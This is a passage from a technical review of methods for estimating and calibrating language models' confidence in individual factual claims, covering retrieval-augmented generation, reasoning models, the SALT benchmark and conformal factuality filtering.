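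The admissions were still much better than random. Yang and colleagues counted an admission as justified if it concerned a specific detail and the model also failed a direct question about that detail. 81% of Mistral-7B's admissions were justified on biographies and 55% on LongFact. Random admissions would have been justified about 61% and 14% of the time, assuming the model fails direct questions about as often as it originally made false claims.

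But this may not be knowledge of the model's own limits. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on data built from Mistral-7B's errors instead of its own. On biographies, the share of justified admissions fell only from 71% to 68%, and accuracy from 71% to 69%. They take the drop as evidence that a model should learn from its own errors. But the drop is small, which suggests that most of what Llama learned, such as which kinds of detail tend to be wrong, applies to both models. Dates made up 39% of Llama's expressions of uncertainty on biographies.

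CURE's accuracy figures are hard to interpret for a related reason. VeriScore extracted the claims from the untrained model's answers, but CURE lists its own claims, so the two sets may differ in difficulty. In one example used to create the training data, about the 1886 Haymarket riot in Chicago, the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before gets a confidence of 0.4, while the claim that they killed "several" gets 0.95. The final answer uses only the vaguer claim, which is sensible but raises accuracy by making the answer less specific.

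### Confidences that collapse to a few values

Rewarding accuracy and confidence together can make the stated confidences less informative. In CURE's experiments with a single GRPO reward for both, about 95% of the confidences were above 0.9. Accuracy on FactBench was 83.9%, almost the same as the 84.4% from staged training, but AUROC was at most 0.62, compared with 0.67 for staged training.

The team gives two reasons. First, as the model became more accurate, high confidence was usually right, so training gave it little incentive to use low values. Second, sampled answers made different claims, and the number of true claims affected the reward more than how well the confidence scores matched the claims' accuracy. DPO avoids this second problem by comparing answers that make identical claims. GRPO did no better when the team used it to train confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.60.

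Yet LoVeC's GRPO version worked well. One reason may be how its reward is balanced. In LoVeC, a false sentence with confidence 0 earns 31.6, almost as much as the 33.1 for a true sentence with confidence 1. In CURE's combined reward, the same two cases earn 0.4 and 1.4, so making true claims matters far more. LoVeC also first trained the model to imitate ratings from the whole scale, which gave it some practice with low scores before reinforcement learning.

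The starting point matters because a model can learn only from the confidences it states during training. Wang and colleagues show that if a model states one value with probability 1 − ε, the total training signal for changing that choice is at most 2ε times the range of possible rewards. For example, if it states 0.95 in 98% of cases, the limit is 4% of that range.

They saw the effect when they trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems, rewarding correct answers and penalising the squared error of the model's confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not improve. On a harder set of problems, the trained model's accuracy fell by 39.1%, while its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

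Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer's target confidence is the average of the question's success rate and either 1 if the answer is correct or 0 if it is wrong. For a question with a 30% success rate, a correct answer gets 0.65 and a wrong one 0.15. The training set contains equal numbers of answers for every target value, so the model trains on the whole range.

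Adding this preparation before the same reinforcement learning raised AUROC on maths from 0.82 to 0.86 and lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09. On general questions that differed from the training data, it improved ranking less, raising AUROC from 0.69 to 0.71, but lowered ECE from 0.31 to 0.18. CalibSFT alone lowered AUROC on those questions from 0.66 to 0.61, though it also lowered ECE from 0.47 to 0.25. All of these tasks have a single answer, so a success rate is easy to compute. In a long text, the claims change from one sample to the next, so the method would first have to match claims across samples.

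## FRANQ: text written from retrieved sources

Most of the tests so far used text that a model wrote from memory. Many systems instead use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds documents related to the request and adds them to the model's prompt. A claim in the answer is faithful if the documents support it and factual if it is true.

Suppose a model writes Mara Ellin's biography from a museum web page. The page gives her birthplace as Bergen and mentions that she studied sculpture in Paris, but has no dates or prizes. Four of the claims then fall into four different groups:

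| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the page | She was born in Bergen | She studied sculpture in Paris |
| Not supported by the page | She was born in 1911 | She won the national arts prize in 1952 |

A checker that only compares the biography with the page would accept the error about Paris and flag the correct birth year.

Researchers disagree about which standard to use. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, counted unsupported claims as errors even if they might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when the source doesn't mention payment. They did this because models often get such details wrong, partly due to outdated knowledge. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that a true claim should not count as an error just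 because the documents omit it. Their method, FRANQ, uses faithfulness only as a step towards estimating factuality.

### Why copied claims look certain

With the museum page in the prompt, "Paris" becomes a very probable continuation of "studied sculpture in", whether or not the page is right. Sampling has the same weakness, because every sampled biography can copy an error from the page.

The FRANQ data show this effect in long answers by Llama 3B. A random supported claim had a higher token probability than a random unsupported one 61% of the time. When the researchers removed the documents and scored the same words again, this fell to 27%. Without the documents, the model would therefore often have assigned a low probability to supported claims.

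Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, found that even irrelevant documents can make a model look more certain. On short questions from PopQA, the entropy of Llama 2 7B's answers averaged 1.29 without documents, 1.11 with a deliberately irrelevant document and 0.34 with one that contained the answer. Average semantic entropy also fell when it should have risen, dropping from 4.15 to 3.55 on questions where a document found by keyword search turned a right answer into a wrong one.

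Newer models show a related effect, though less consistently. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) covers questions that three models, including Llama 4 and Qwen3, answered correctly both with and without documents. Relevant documents significantly raised the average token probability in seven of twelve combinations of model and question set. The higher confidence was appropriate because the answers were right, but a wrong document can also raise confidence.

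### Two estimates of truth, weighted by support

FRANQ starts from the fact that a claim is either supported or unsupported by the documents. Its probability of being true is therefore:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true | unsupported)

The program replaces these probabilities with quantities it can compute:

confidence = s × a + (1 − s) × b

- s is AlignScore's estimate of how well the documents support the claim.
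- a is the product of the claim's token probabilities with the documents in the prompt.
- b is the same product with the documents removed.

To compute b, the program runs the model over the words it has already written, without generating new text. It leaves out the documents, on the reasoning that an unsupported claim must come from the model's memory and the documents would only distort a measure of the model's recall. A supported claim can still be wrong if the model misapplies the evidence, for example by picking the wrong name from a passage that mentions several, and a is meant to reflect that risk.

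Ellin's birth year is not on the museum page, so suppose s is 0.05. If a is 0.60 and b is 0.40, then:

confidence = 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.41

Nearly all of the score comes from the model's memory, as intended. The claim about Paris shows the method's main weakness. Suppose s is 0.95, a is 0.85 and b is 0.14. The confidence is then 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.81, about twice the confidence for the correct birth year. The low value of b is the only sign that the page may be wrong, but its weight in the formula is just 0.05.

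Many claims are only partly supported. One retrieved passage stated that most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days, and the model wrote that this was the best time to harvest them. AlignScore gave that claim 0.61. Rounding such scores to 0 or 1 lowered FRANQ's AUPRC on Llama 3B's long answers from 0.140 to 0.111.

### Calibration within each branch

The raw values of a and b are usually far below the share of claims that are true. FRANQ's main version corrects them with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases to labelled claims. The function replaces each raw score with the share of labelled claims with similar scores that were true.

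The program fits one function for a using only supported claims and another for b using only unsupported ones. Suppose 97% of supported claims with a near 0.60 were true, and 85% of unsupported claims with b near 0.40 were true. The confidence in Ellin's birth year then rises from 0.41 to 0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.86.

Fitting both functions on all the claims together could make unsupported claims with a low b seem more likely to be true than they are. Many supported claims are true but have a low b, because the model copied facts it hadn't learned.

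On Llama 3B's long answers, calibration within each branch reduced ECE from 0.44 to 0.03. This is weak evidence that the scores are useful, because about 94% of the claims were true and giving every claim a confidence of 0.94 would also produce an ECE near zero.

### Small and uneven gains on long answers

Fadeeva and colleagues tested FRANQ on 76 questions. They took 44 from RAGTruth, choosing those that had produced the most unsupported claims, and had GPT-4 write 32 more, including one about how solar power generates electricity. Four small models answered each question using three Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o labelled every claim for faithfulness and factuality, and people rechecked the claims it hadn't labelled true.

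The prompt instructed the models to take half of their claims from the retrieved passages and half from their own knowledge. As a result, between 54% and 65% of the claims were unsupported. RAG prompts usually instruct models to rely on the passages, so FRANQ's memory-based estimate had a larger role in this test than it normally would.

For each measure, the table compares FRANQ's main version with the best general method among token-based scores, CCP and asking the model whether the claim is true. For AUPRC, false claims are the class to detect.

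| Model | AUPRC, guessing | AUPRC, best general method | AUPRC, FRANQ | PRR, best general method | PRR, FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.06 | 0.117 | 0.140 | 0.207 | 0.223 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.06 | 0.162 | 0.173 | 0.258 | 0.354 |
| Llama 8B | 0.05 | 0.102 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.184 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.06 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.216 | 0.208 |

FRANQ was ahead in five of the eight comparisons. Its lead in AUPRC on Llama 3B was small relative to the reported margin of 0.012 on both scores. Precision was also low. An AUPRC of 0.140 means that, averaged over thresholds, only about one in seven flagged claims was false.

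A FRANQ version scored best in seven of the eight comparisons, but not always the same version. The paper states that one of the three versions came first in every setting, but in its own table, maximum token entropy beat them all on Llama 8B, with an AUPRC of 0.102 against 0.081 for the best FRANQ version. The version that calibrates on all claims together was far ahead on Gemma 4B, with an AUPRC of 0.150 and a PRR of 0.401, but did worse than guessing on Llama 8B. The Llama 8B test included only about 25 false claims, so some of this variation is probably chance.

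The evidence for removing the documents is clearer when the test includes only unsupported claims. On Llama 3B's unsupported claims, token probability had an AUROC of 0.67 without the documents and 0.54 with them, while CCP had 0.59. The choice of score for supported claims had little effect on FRANQ's overall results.

### Irrelevant and falsified passages

Fadeeva and colleagues also tested what happens when retrieval goes wrong, but only on short answers. For short answers, FRANQ normally replaces both a and b with measures of agreement among sampled answers, so the results are weak evidence about long text.

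In the first test, they replaced half of the passages with unrelated ones. FRANQ's AUPRC for Llama 3B was 0.695, barely above the 0.687 of the best general method. In the second, GPT-4o rewrote half of the passages to include plausible errors, such as altered dates and names. FRANQ scored 0.813, compared with 0.801 for token probability without the documents and 0.782 for the best general method.

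For the second test, however, the researchers changed the formula so that supported answers were also scored by token probability without the documents. The same change would lower the confidence in Ellin's Paris claim from 0.81 to 0.14, but it would also lower the scores of obscure facts that a model had copied correctly. An operator would need some idea of how reliable the documents are before choosing between the two versions.

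### Measuring reliance on memory inside the model

Other detectors use the model's internal computations to trace where a claim came from. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examines the two main parts of each layer. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens, including the retrieved documents, while feed-forward networks supply much of what the model learned in training.

ReDeEP's source score measures how similar each new token's internal representation is to those of the document tokens that receive the most attention. Its memory score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's predicted next word. The method adds the memory scores from selected layers and subtracts the source scores, each with a fitted weight. A high total suggests that the model has departed from its documents.

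The main test used RAGTruth, which contains 17,790 responses by six models from 2023. The models answered everyday questions, described restaurants from structured data and summarized news. Annotators marked unsupported or contradictory spans in 43% of the responses. A later team added responses by Llama 3 8B. On these, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the next-best method and 0.62 for perplexity. The results for older models are less reliable, because the table lists identical figures for perplexity and three other baselines on Llama 2 7B and 13B.

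ReDeEP averages its scores over a whole response, so these results don't show how well it finds a single unsupported claim. It also targets faithfulness, not factuality. *InterpDetect* (2025), which builds on ReDeEP, warns that models can also rely too heavily on retrieved text. In the Ellin example, copying "Paris" from the museum page would look like good use of the source.

### Summaries

The natural standard for a summary is whether the source supports its claims, because the reader wants to know what the article contains. Adding a claim that isn't in the article misrepresents the article, even if the claim is true. FRANQ's memory-based estimate is therefore of little use for summaries, and the main quantity of interest is s.

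Comparing the claim with the source is usually the best way to estimate s. AlignScore, which makes this comparison, separated supported from unsupported claims in Llama 3B's long answers with an AUROC of 0.86, while the best token-based score reached 0.64. AlignScore does not use the model's own uncertainty.

In RAGTruth, the share of summaries with at least one marked span ranged from 6% for GPT-3.5 to 65% for Mistral 7B. Summaries of longer articles had more errors, averaging 0.29 marked spans for the shortest third of articles and 0.44 for the longest third.

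Niu and colleagues found these spans hard to locate, even for detectors that could read the article:

| Detector, tested on summaries | Share of flagged text that was wrong | Share of wrong text found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo with a prompt | 15% | 65% |
| Llama 2 13B trained on RAGTruth | 52% | 31% |

SelfCheckGPT compared each summary with three others by the same model. Its F1 for deciding whether a summary contained an error was 0.40, compared with 0.59 for the trained detector.

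These figures are from 2024 and may not hold for newer models, but researchers still depend on the same data. *CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public RAG dataset with human labels detailed enough for testing individual tokens, and *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) also uses its question answers and news summaries.

### Long reports with citations

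A report can also cite the wrong document for a true claim. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that correctly states a drug's standard dose as 100 mg but cites a source that lists 10 mg.

Two small Llama models wrote reports from up to 15 documents, and each citation received a score as the model wrote its number. The score combines four internal measurements, including the similarity between the citation and the source text and the size of the feed-forward update. Llama-3.1-70B labelled the citations and agreed substantially with human assessors (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

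FACTUM detected wrong citations with an AUROC of 0.74 in reports by Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged about 1,100 tokens. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.67, and ReDeEP's two scores had at most 0.61. FACTUM caught 69% of the wrong citations, but two-thirds of the citations it flagged were correct. The test included only 107 wrong citations.

Dassen and colleagues also dispute ReDeEP's explanation of errors. In their data, correct citations came with larger feed-forward updates, which they interpret as the model's stored knowledge supporting the retrieved text. The two findings may be compatible, because ReDeEP measures changes in the predicted word over a whole answer, while FACTUM measures the size of the update at one citation number.

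In *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026) attach a confidence estimate to individual claims in a report. Their system divides the topic into smaller questions and estimates its confidence while searching for the answers. But they measured calibration on a separate set of research questions, not on claims in finished reports. On those questions, their system's normalized ECE was 0.34, only slightly better than Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.36.

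Some evaluators now judge citations and facts separately. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, includes a prompt that checks a claim first against its original citation and then against all the evidence collected. These checks could provide the labels needed to test confidence in both citation support and factual accuracy, although they produce verdicts such as "partial" instead of probabilities.

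Confidence that a document supports a claim can also determine when a program searches for more evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod and Erk, 2026) uses a small model to estimate how well a document supports each claim. The program accepts claims that score at least 0.80, rejects those at 0.25 or below and searches trusted websites for the rest. On 300 biomedical statements, the search step raised F1 from 62.0% to 66.7%. If the museum page were the document for the Ellin biography, the program would still accept the false claim about Paris without a search, and it could reject her correct birth year because the page doesn't mention it.

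## SALT: testing confidence where every answer is known

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses tasks with only one correct answer, which a program works out in advance, to avoid errors in the labels. Its benchmark, SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), needs no fact-checker, but none of its answers is ordinary prose.

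### Six tasks with one correct answer each

A program generates new problems on demand, so models are unlikely to have memorized the answers. The main analysis uses six tasks:

| Task | What the model must write | Prompts | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | The partner of every letter in a sequence (A with T, C with G) | 300 | 28,972 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 300 | 8,618 |
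| First-order logic | The truth value of every variable that follows from some formulas | 400 | 8,410 |
| Words collection | All words of one kind in a passage, such as colours, in order | 300 | 6,000 |
| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input | 148 | 1,934 |
| Matrix multiplication | Every entry of the product of two matrices | 300 | 863 |

A unit is the smallest piece of an answer that has meaning on its own, such as one matrix entry, so it serves as an atomic claim. A program splits the final answer at commas or spaces and compares each unit with the correct unit at the same position. A unit is correct only if it matches exactly, so if the right entry is 135, then 13 and −135 are both wrong.

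Some of these answers are short. A matrix multiplication answer has fewer than three units on average, compared with about 97 for a DNA answer, and each task counts equally in the overall results.

Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, from open ones with 0.5 billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025. Even the simple tasks were hard for many models. On average, the models got 38% of the units right in DNA translation and 68% in code.

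The team computed confidence from the token probabilities in each unit or asked the model to state it. They didn't test probes or agreement between sampled answers, so SALT provides no evidence about agreement, the untrained method that did best on biographies.

### Ranking across responses and within one

Most of the AUROC figures for biographies are computed on claims pooled from many texts, so a method can score well partly by recognizing which people are obscure.

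Suppose a model solves an easy matrix problem and a hard one, writing five entries each time:

| Answer | Scores of correct entries | Scores of wrong entries | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.90 | 0.94 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.26, 0.24, 0.14, 0.10 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Both, pooled | All five | All five | 20/25 = 0.80 |

The pooled AUROC is high because the scores separate the easy answer from the hard one, but they rank entries within each answer no better than chance. A threshold of 0.5 would miss the error in the easy answer and flag every entry in the hard one, including its one correct entry. Someone reading only the Ellin biography needs scores that rank its claims well against each other.

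Amit and colleagues call the pooled measure macro-AUROC and the within-response measure micro-AUROC. They took the terms from *CLUE* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which reports both measures without defining them. The names are easy to misread because machine-learning papers more often use "micro" for pooled results and "macro" for averages over groups.

Within single responses, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, in some cases no better than chance.

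Related work on whole answers also finds that ranking is harder when the question stays the same. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had five reasoning models answer the same maths and science questions many times. For all five models, all four token-based scores were better at identifying questions the model usually got right than at picking out the right answers to a single question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the scores were close to chance within a question.

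In the extreme case, a detector gives every answer to a question the same score. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) points out that such a detector always has an AUROC of 0.5 within a question, even if its pooled AUROC is high. The same applies to claims in a biography, so studies of long-form text should report both pooled AUROC and AUROC within each text.

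### What improves ranking and what damages it

In SALT, pooled AUROC was higher for lines, such as rows of a matrix, than for single units. The difference was small for DNA translation and large for word lists. Amit and colleagues don't claim to fully explain this. One possible reason is that a unit may be only one or two tokens long, so its score is based on little information, while a line's score combines information from many tokens.

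In prose, however, Bouchard and colleagues found that claims were easier to rank than sentences. They compared each statement with sampled texts, and a long sentence is more likely than a short claim to contain a detail the samples omit. SALT's result is therefore a poor reason to score prose by sentence instead of by claim.

Token-based scores beat stated confidence at both ranking and calibration, though these models were not specially trained to state confidence, unlike those in LoVeC. The sum of the log probabilities ranked units best. It gives the same order as the product of the probabilities, which is biased against longer units. That bias is usually a weakness in prose, but it may help in SALT because longer numbers tend to be harder to compute.

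The weak ranking within responses is relevant to token probabilities beyond SALT. Each SALT unit has only one correct form and position, so its probability reflects little of the uncertainty about wording and topic that CCP tries to filter out. Even so, the scores often failed to identify the errors.

Calibration can make ranking worse. The team compared several ways of turning raw scores into probabilities. The lowest ECE came from replacing each score with the share of correct units in its bin, but this also lowered AUROC. The Ellin claims show why. With one bin above 0.5 and one below, the scores become:

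| Claims | Raw scores | Share true | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian, painter, Bergen, Paris | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 1911, prize | 0.40, 0.20 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |

ECE falls from 0.13 to 0, but AUROC also falls, from 0.88 to 0.63, because the false claim about Paris now ties with three true ones. Using more bins would reduce the ties, but each bin would contain fewer labelled units, so the bins could end up in the wrong order by chance. A program can avoid the problem by ranking claims with the raw scores and showing readers the calibrated ones.

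### Reasoning raises accuracy but weakens ranking

Amit and colleagues compared ordinary models with reasoning-trained versions of the same size and design. They also prompted ordinary models to reason step by step before answering. Both kinds of reasoning made answers more accurate and lowered AUROC. Reasoning-trained versions got about 78% more units right than the ordinary models, in relative terms.

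The size of the loss in ranking is unclear. The main text gives a 23.3% relative fall in AUROC, but an appendix gives median falls of about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for step-by-step prompts and 11.6% for the two together. From 0.70, a 5% fall leaves 0.67 and a 23.3% fall leaves 0.54, which is little better than guessing.

Reasoning models had better ECE than ordinary ones, but in a statistical analysis, higher accuracy explained the whole improvement. At the same accuracy, reasoning models were no better calibrated.

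*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) proposes a mechanism based on models that answer questions about images. Such a model's reasoning has usually reached the final answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens are highly probable whether or not the reasoning was sound. In one example, a model's confidence in a wrong measurement of 3 inches rises as its reasoning converges on that number. The same thing could happen with SALT's token-based scores, which also cover only the final answer.

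Results from *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) fit this account. On questions about images, the entropy of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.90 for the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.49 for its reasoning version. The entropy of the reasoning text had an AUROC of 0.79, so some of the lost information may be recoverable from that text.

AUROC can also fall because reasoning removes the easy errors. Suppose reasoning corrected the claim about Ellin's prize, and the corrected claim scored 0.80. Five of the six claims would then be true instead of four. With the other scores unchanged, AUROC would still drop from 0.88 to 0.80, because the only false claim left is the one with the misleadingly high score.

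This can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning also raises confidence in wrong answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice science questions. Step-by-step prompting raised its accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7% and lowered AUROC from 0.86 to 0.77. In another model, the remaining wrong answers had probabilities almost as high as answers in general.

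Agreement between samples seems to remain more reliable than other confidence measures when models reason. Welch and colleagues found that it stayed reliable and often improved, and Cheng and colleagues also found consistency methods more robust than the alternatives. Although reasoning models make fewer errors, agreement is less likely to expose the ones they do make. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models and found that two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of maths problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51%.

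These studies mostly used questions with short answers, and there is less evidence from prose. Before CURE's training, the reasoning model Qwen3-4B ranked claims in biographies worse than Llama-3.1-8B did, but the two models differ in much more than reasoning.

### How earlier errors affect later ones

Models made more errors late in their SALT answers than early. When 15% of the earlier units were wrong, the next unit was right only about half the time. This doesn't prove that errors cause further errors, because a hard problem can produce errors throughout an answer.

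To test for a causal effect, Amit and colleagues edited the models' own answers to the DNA task. Each output letter depends on one input letter, so changing earlier output doesn't change what the next letter should be. The experiment had four steps:

1. Take a model's answer up to a chosen position.
2. Replace some correct letters with wrong ones, or some wrong letters with correct ones.
3. Have the model write the next letter again.
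4. Compare the result with the letter it writes after the unedited text.

Corrupting earlier letters lowered the chance of a correct next letter by 23 percentage points on average, while correcting them raised it by 12 points. When the analysis included both measures, the share of correct letters in the whole preceding answer had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters.

Length had a separate effect that levelled off, with 95% of the decline occurring within roughly the first 67 letters. Amit and colleagues therefore treat length as a limited background effect and earlier errors as the main cause. But the decline before that point was large. Even with every earlier letter correct, their fitted curve falls from 0.92 near the start to about 0.23 in the longest answers. They also didn't vary length experimentally, so this part of the result is only a correlation.

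The DNA task may exaggerate how much errors spread. A model can use the letters it has already written to find its place in the input, and corrupted letters would make that harder. A model writing a biography doesn't have to keep track of its place in an input.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with a different task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted errors into the record of earlier answers. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were also affected, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were not. In SALT, however, reasoning models with many earlier errors also made many later ones. The SALT comparison did not involve editing the answers, so it may only show that some problems were hard from start to finish. The reasoning models in the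 running-total task also worked out each turn afresh, whereas a SALT answer is one continuous text.

Researchers have studied the problem in prose since at least 2023, when *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, by Zhang, Press and colleagues, showed that models invent false claims to justify an earlier wrong answer. When asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%. This supports questioning a model outside the original text, as IUQ does.

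Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often unsupported claims follow one another in Qwen3 models' long answers to LongFact++ prompts. For the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. About 29% of claims there were unsupported after a supported claim, so the rate after an unsupported claim would be about 50%. Neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail, which could explain some of the increase without one error causing the next.

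Chakrabarti also found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. Later errors may therefore look more certain than the first.

### Right answers in the wrong position

SALT's labels are exact, but they depend on position. Suppose a passage mentions red, blue, green and yellow, and the model leaves out blue:

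| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | red | blue | green | yellow |
| Model's answer | red | green | yellow | – |
| Label | correct | wrong | wrong | – |

The model made one omission, but two of its three words count as wrong even though both are in the passage. In a long answer, one early omission could make dozens of otherwise correct units count as errors. Fact-checking a biography wouldn't have this problem, because leaving out Ellin's birthplace doesn't make her birth year false.

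This affects the confidence results as well as accuracy. A model may be right to give "green" a high score for belonging in the list, but SALT counts that score as a mistake. Such shifts may explain some of the poor ranking within responses and some of the apparent spread of errors in unedited answers. When Amit and colleagues tried an alignment method that allows for skipped units, accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. They kept strict matching for the main results because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is still an error. They report how alignment affects accuracy but not AUROC, so it is unknown how much the shifts affect ranking.

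Errors on SALT also have different causes from errors in a biography. The SALT prompt contains nearly everything the model needs, so most errors are slips in reading, counting or calculating. A false claim about Ellin's studies would more likely come from missing or mistaken knowledge. SALT is therefore of little use for studying false beliefs that a model states consistently, which are among the hardest errors to detect in prose.

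A confidence score chosen on SALT may not transfer well to other tasks either. Amit and colleagues compared how SALT and two other benchmarks ranked the token-based scores. For scores on whole lines, SALT's AUROC rankings had a correlation of 0.68 with those from AIME, a maths competition. They agreed only weakly with those from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, even though its questions also have one correct answer.

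## Conformal factuality: from single claims to a whole passage

A list of claim scores doesn't directly show how far to trust the whole text, because that also depends on whether errors occur together. Suppose a passage makes six claims, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.9. If the claims are independent, all six are true with probability 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. If they aren't, the probability could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. In 100 such passages, about 60 of the 600 claims are false, and those errors could fall in different ways:

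| How the 60 errors fall | Passages with no error | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| One error in each of 60 passages | 40 | 0.90 |
| Independently | about 53 | 0.90 |
| Six errors in each of 10 passages | 90 | 0.90 |

If the confidences are calibrated, the expected share of true claims always equals the average confidence. The average is therefore an estimate of how much of a passage is true, not of whether all of it is true.

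Errors tend to cluster, as they did in SALT's DNA answers and in the Qwen3 answers that Chakrabarti studied, so multiplying the confidences will usually underestimate the chance that a passage is error-free. The lowest confidence is an upper limit, because a passage can't be more likely to be entirely true than its least certain claim. If the Ellin confidences were calibrated, the probability that her biography is error-free would be at most 0.20, and it would be 0.04 if the claims were independent.

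### Combining claim scores

In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, averaging claim scores clearly beat taking the minimum. The geometric mean and a rank-weighted average came close to the plain average, each beating it in roughly a fifth of the combinations of model and scorer. But the target was the share of true claims, which an average estimates, so the result doesn't show which rule best predicts whether a passage has no errors.

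A plain average also ignores subject matter, although a model may know a painter's career well and her childhood poorly. *AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) weights the parts of a text by theme. It samples several answers and compares them using an entailment model, whose neutral outputs help it decide where finer splitting is worthwhile. A Gaussian mixture model then gives each piece of text a probability of belonging to each theme, and these probabilities determine the weights. On biographies and LongFact, its scores correlated with factuality better than those of earlier methods, and it took about 60% less time than splitting everything into atomic claims. As with LUQ, these correlations are for whole texts, not single claims.

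*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* shows how much claim-level error there can be in a passage that scores well overall. The table gives the ECE for Mistral-7B-Instruct when the researchers included the surrounding context in the prompt and asked the model whether each claim was true.

| Dataset | ECE over claims | ECE over whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.25 | 0.08 |
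| LongFact | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| WildHallu | 0.21 | 0.06 |

These confidences would be off by 16 to 25 percentage points on average if printed beside individual claims, which someone who saw only the last column might do.

As in the 2026 comparison, averaged claim scores worked better than semantic entropy for judging whole responses, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.42 respectively on biographies written by Llama3-8B-Instruct. In the same experiments, agreement between samples and the model's own judgement of a claim complemented each other, so combining them improved calibration more than combining two scores of the same kind.

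### A threshold for the whole passage

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, avoid having to model dependence between claims. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from labelled examples so that errors stay within a chosen rate. Here an error means a passage that still contains at least one false claim after filtering. The procedure has four steps:

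1. Collect n passages like those the system will write, score every claim and label it true or false.
2. For each passage, record the highest score given to any false claim. Record 0 if there are no false claims.
3. Sort the n recorded values and take number k as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the error allowance, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In each new passage, keep only the claims that score above the threshold, and have a language model join them into prose.

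With nine passages and an error allowance of 20%, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. These nine recorded values are invented:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of a false claim | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | **0.75** | 0.92 |

The threshold of 0.75 keeps Ellin's nationality, profession and birthplace in the biography, all of which are true. It removes the two false claims, but also her correct birth year.

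The rule works because the new passage is drawn from the same source as the original nine. The highest score among its false claims is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks when added to the nine earlier values, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest of those nine. When that happens, the threshold removes every false claim in the new passage.

The calculation works however the claims depend on one another, because it uses a single number from each passage instead of multiplying confidences. The scores don't need to be calibrated. Dividing them all by ten would also divide the threshold by ten, so the program would keep the same claims. The guarantee holds even when the scores rank claims poorly, but if false claims often score highly, the threshold rises and the filter removes many true claims as well.

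### What the guarantee covers

The formal statement is:

P(the filtered passage contains no false claim) ≥ 1 − α

It rests on three assumptions:

- The labelled passages and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Random draws from the same stream of prompts satisfy this if the model, splitter and scoring method stay the same.
- Joining the remaining claims into prose neither adds nor removes a claim.
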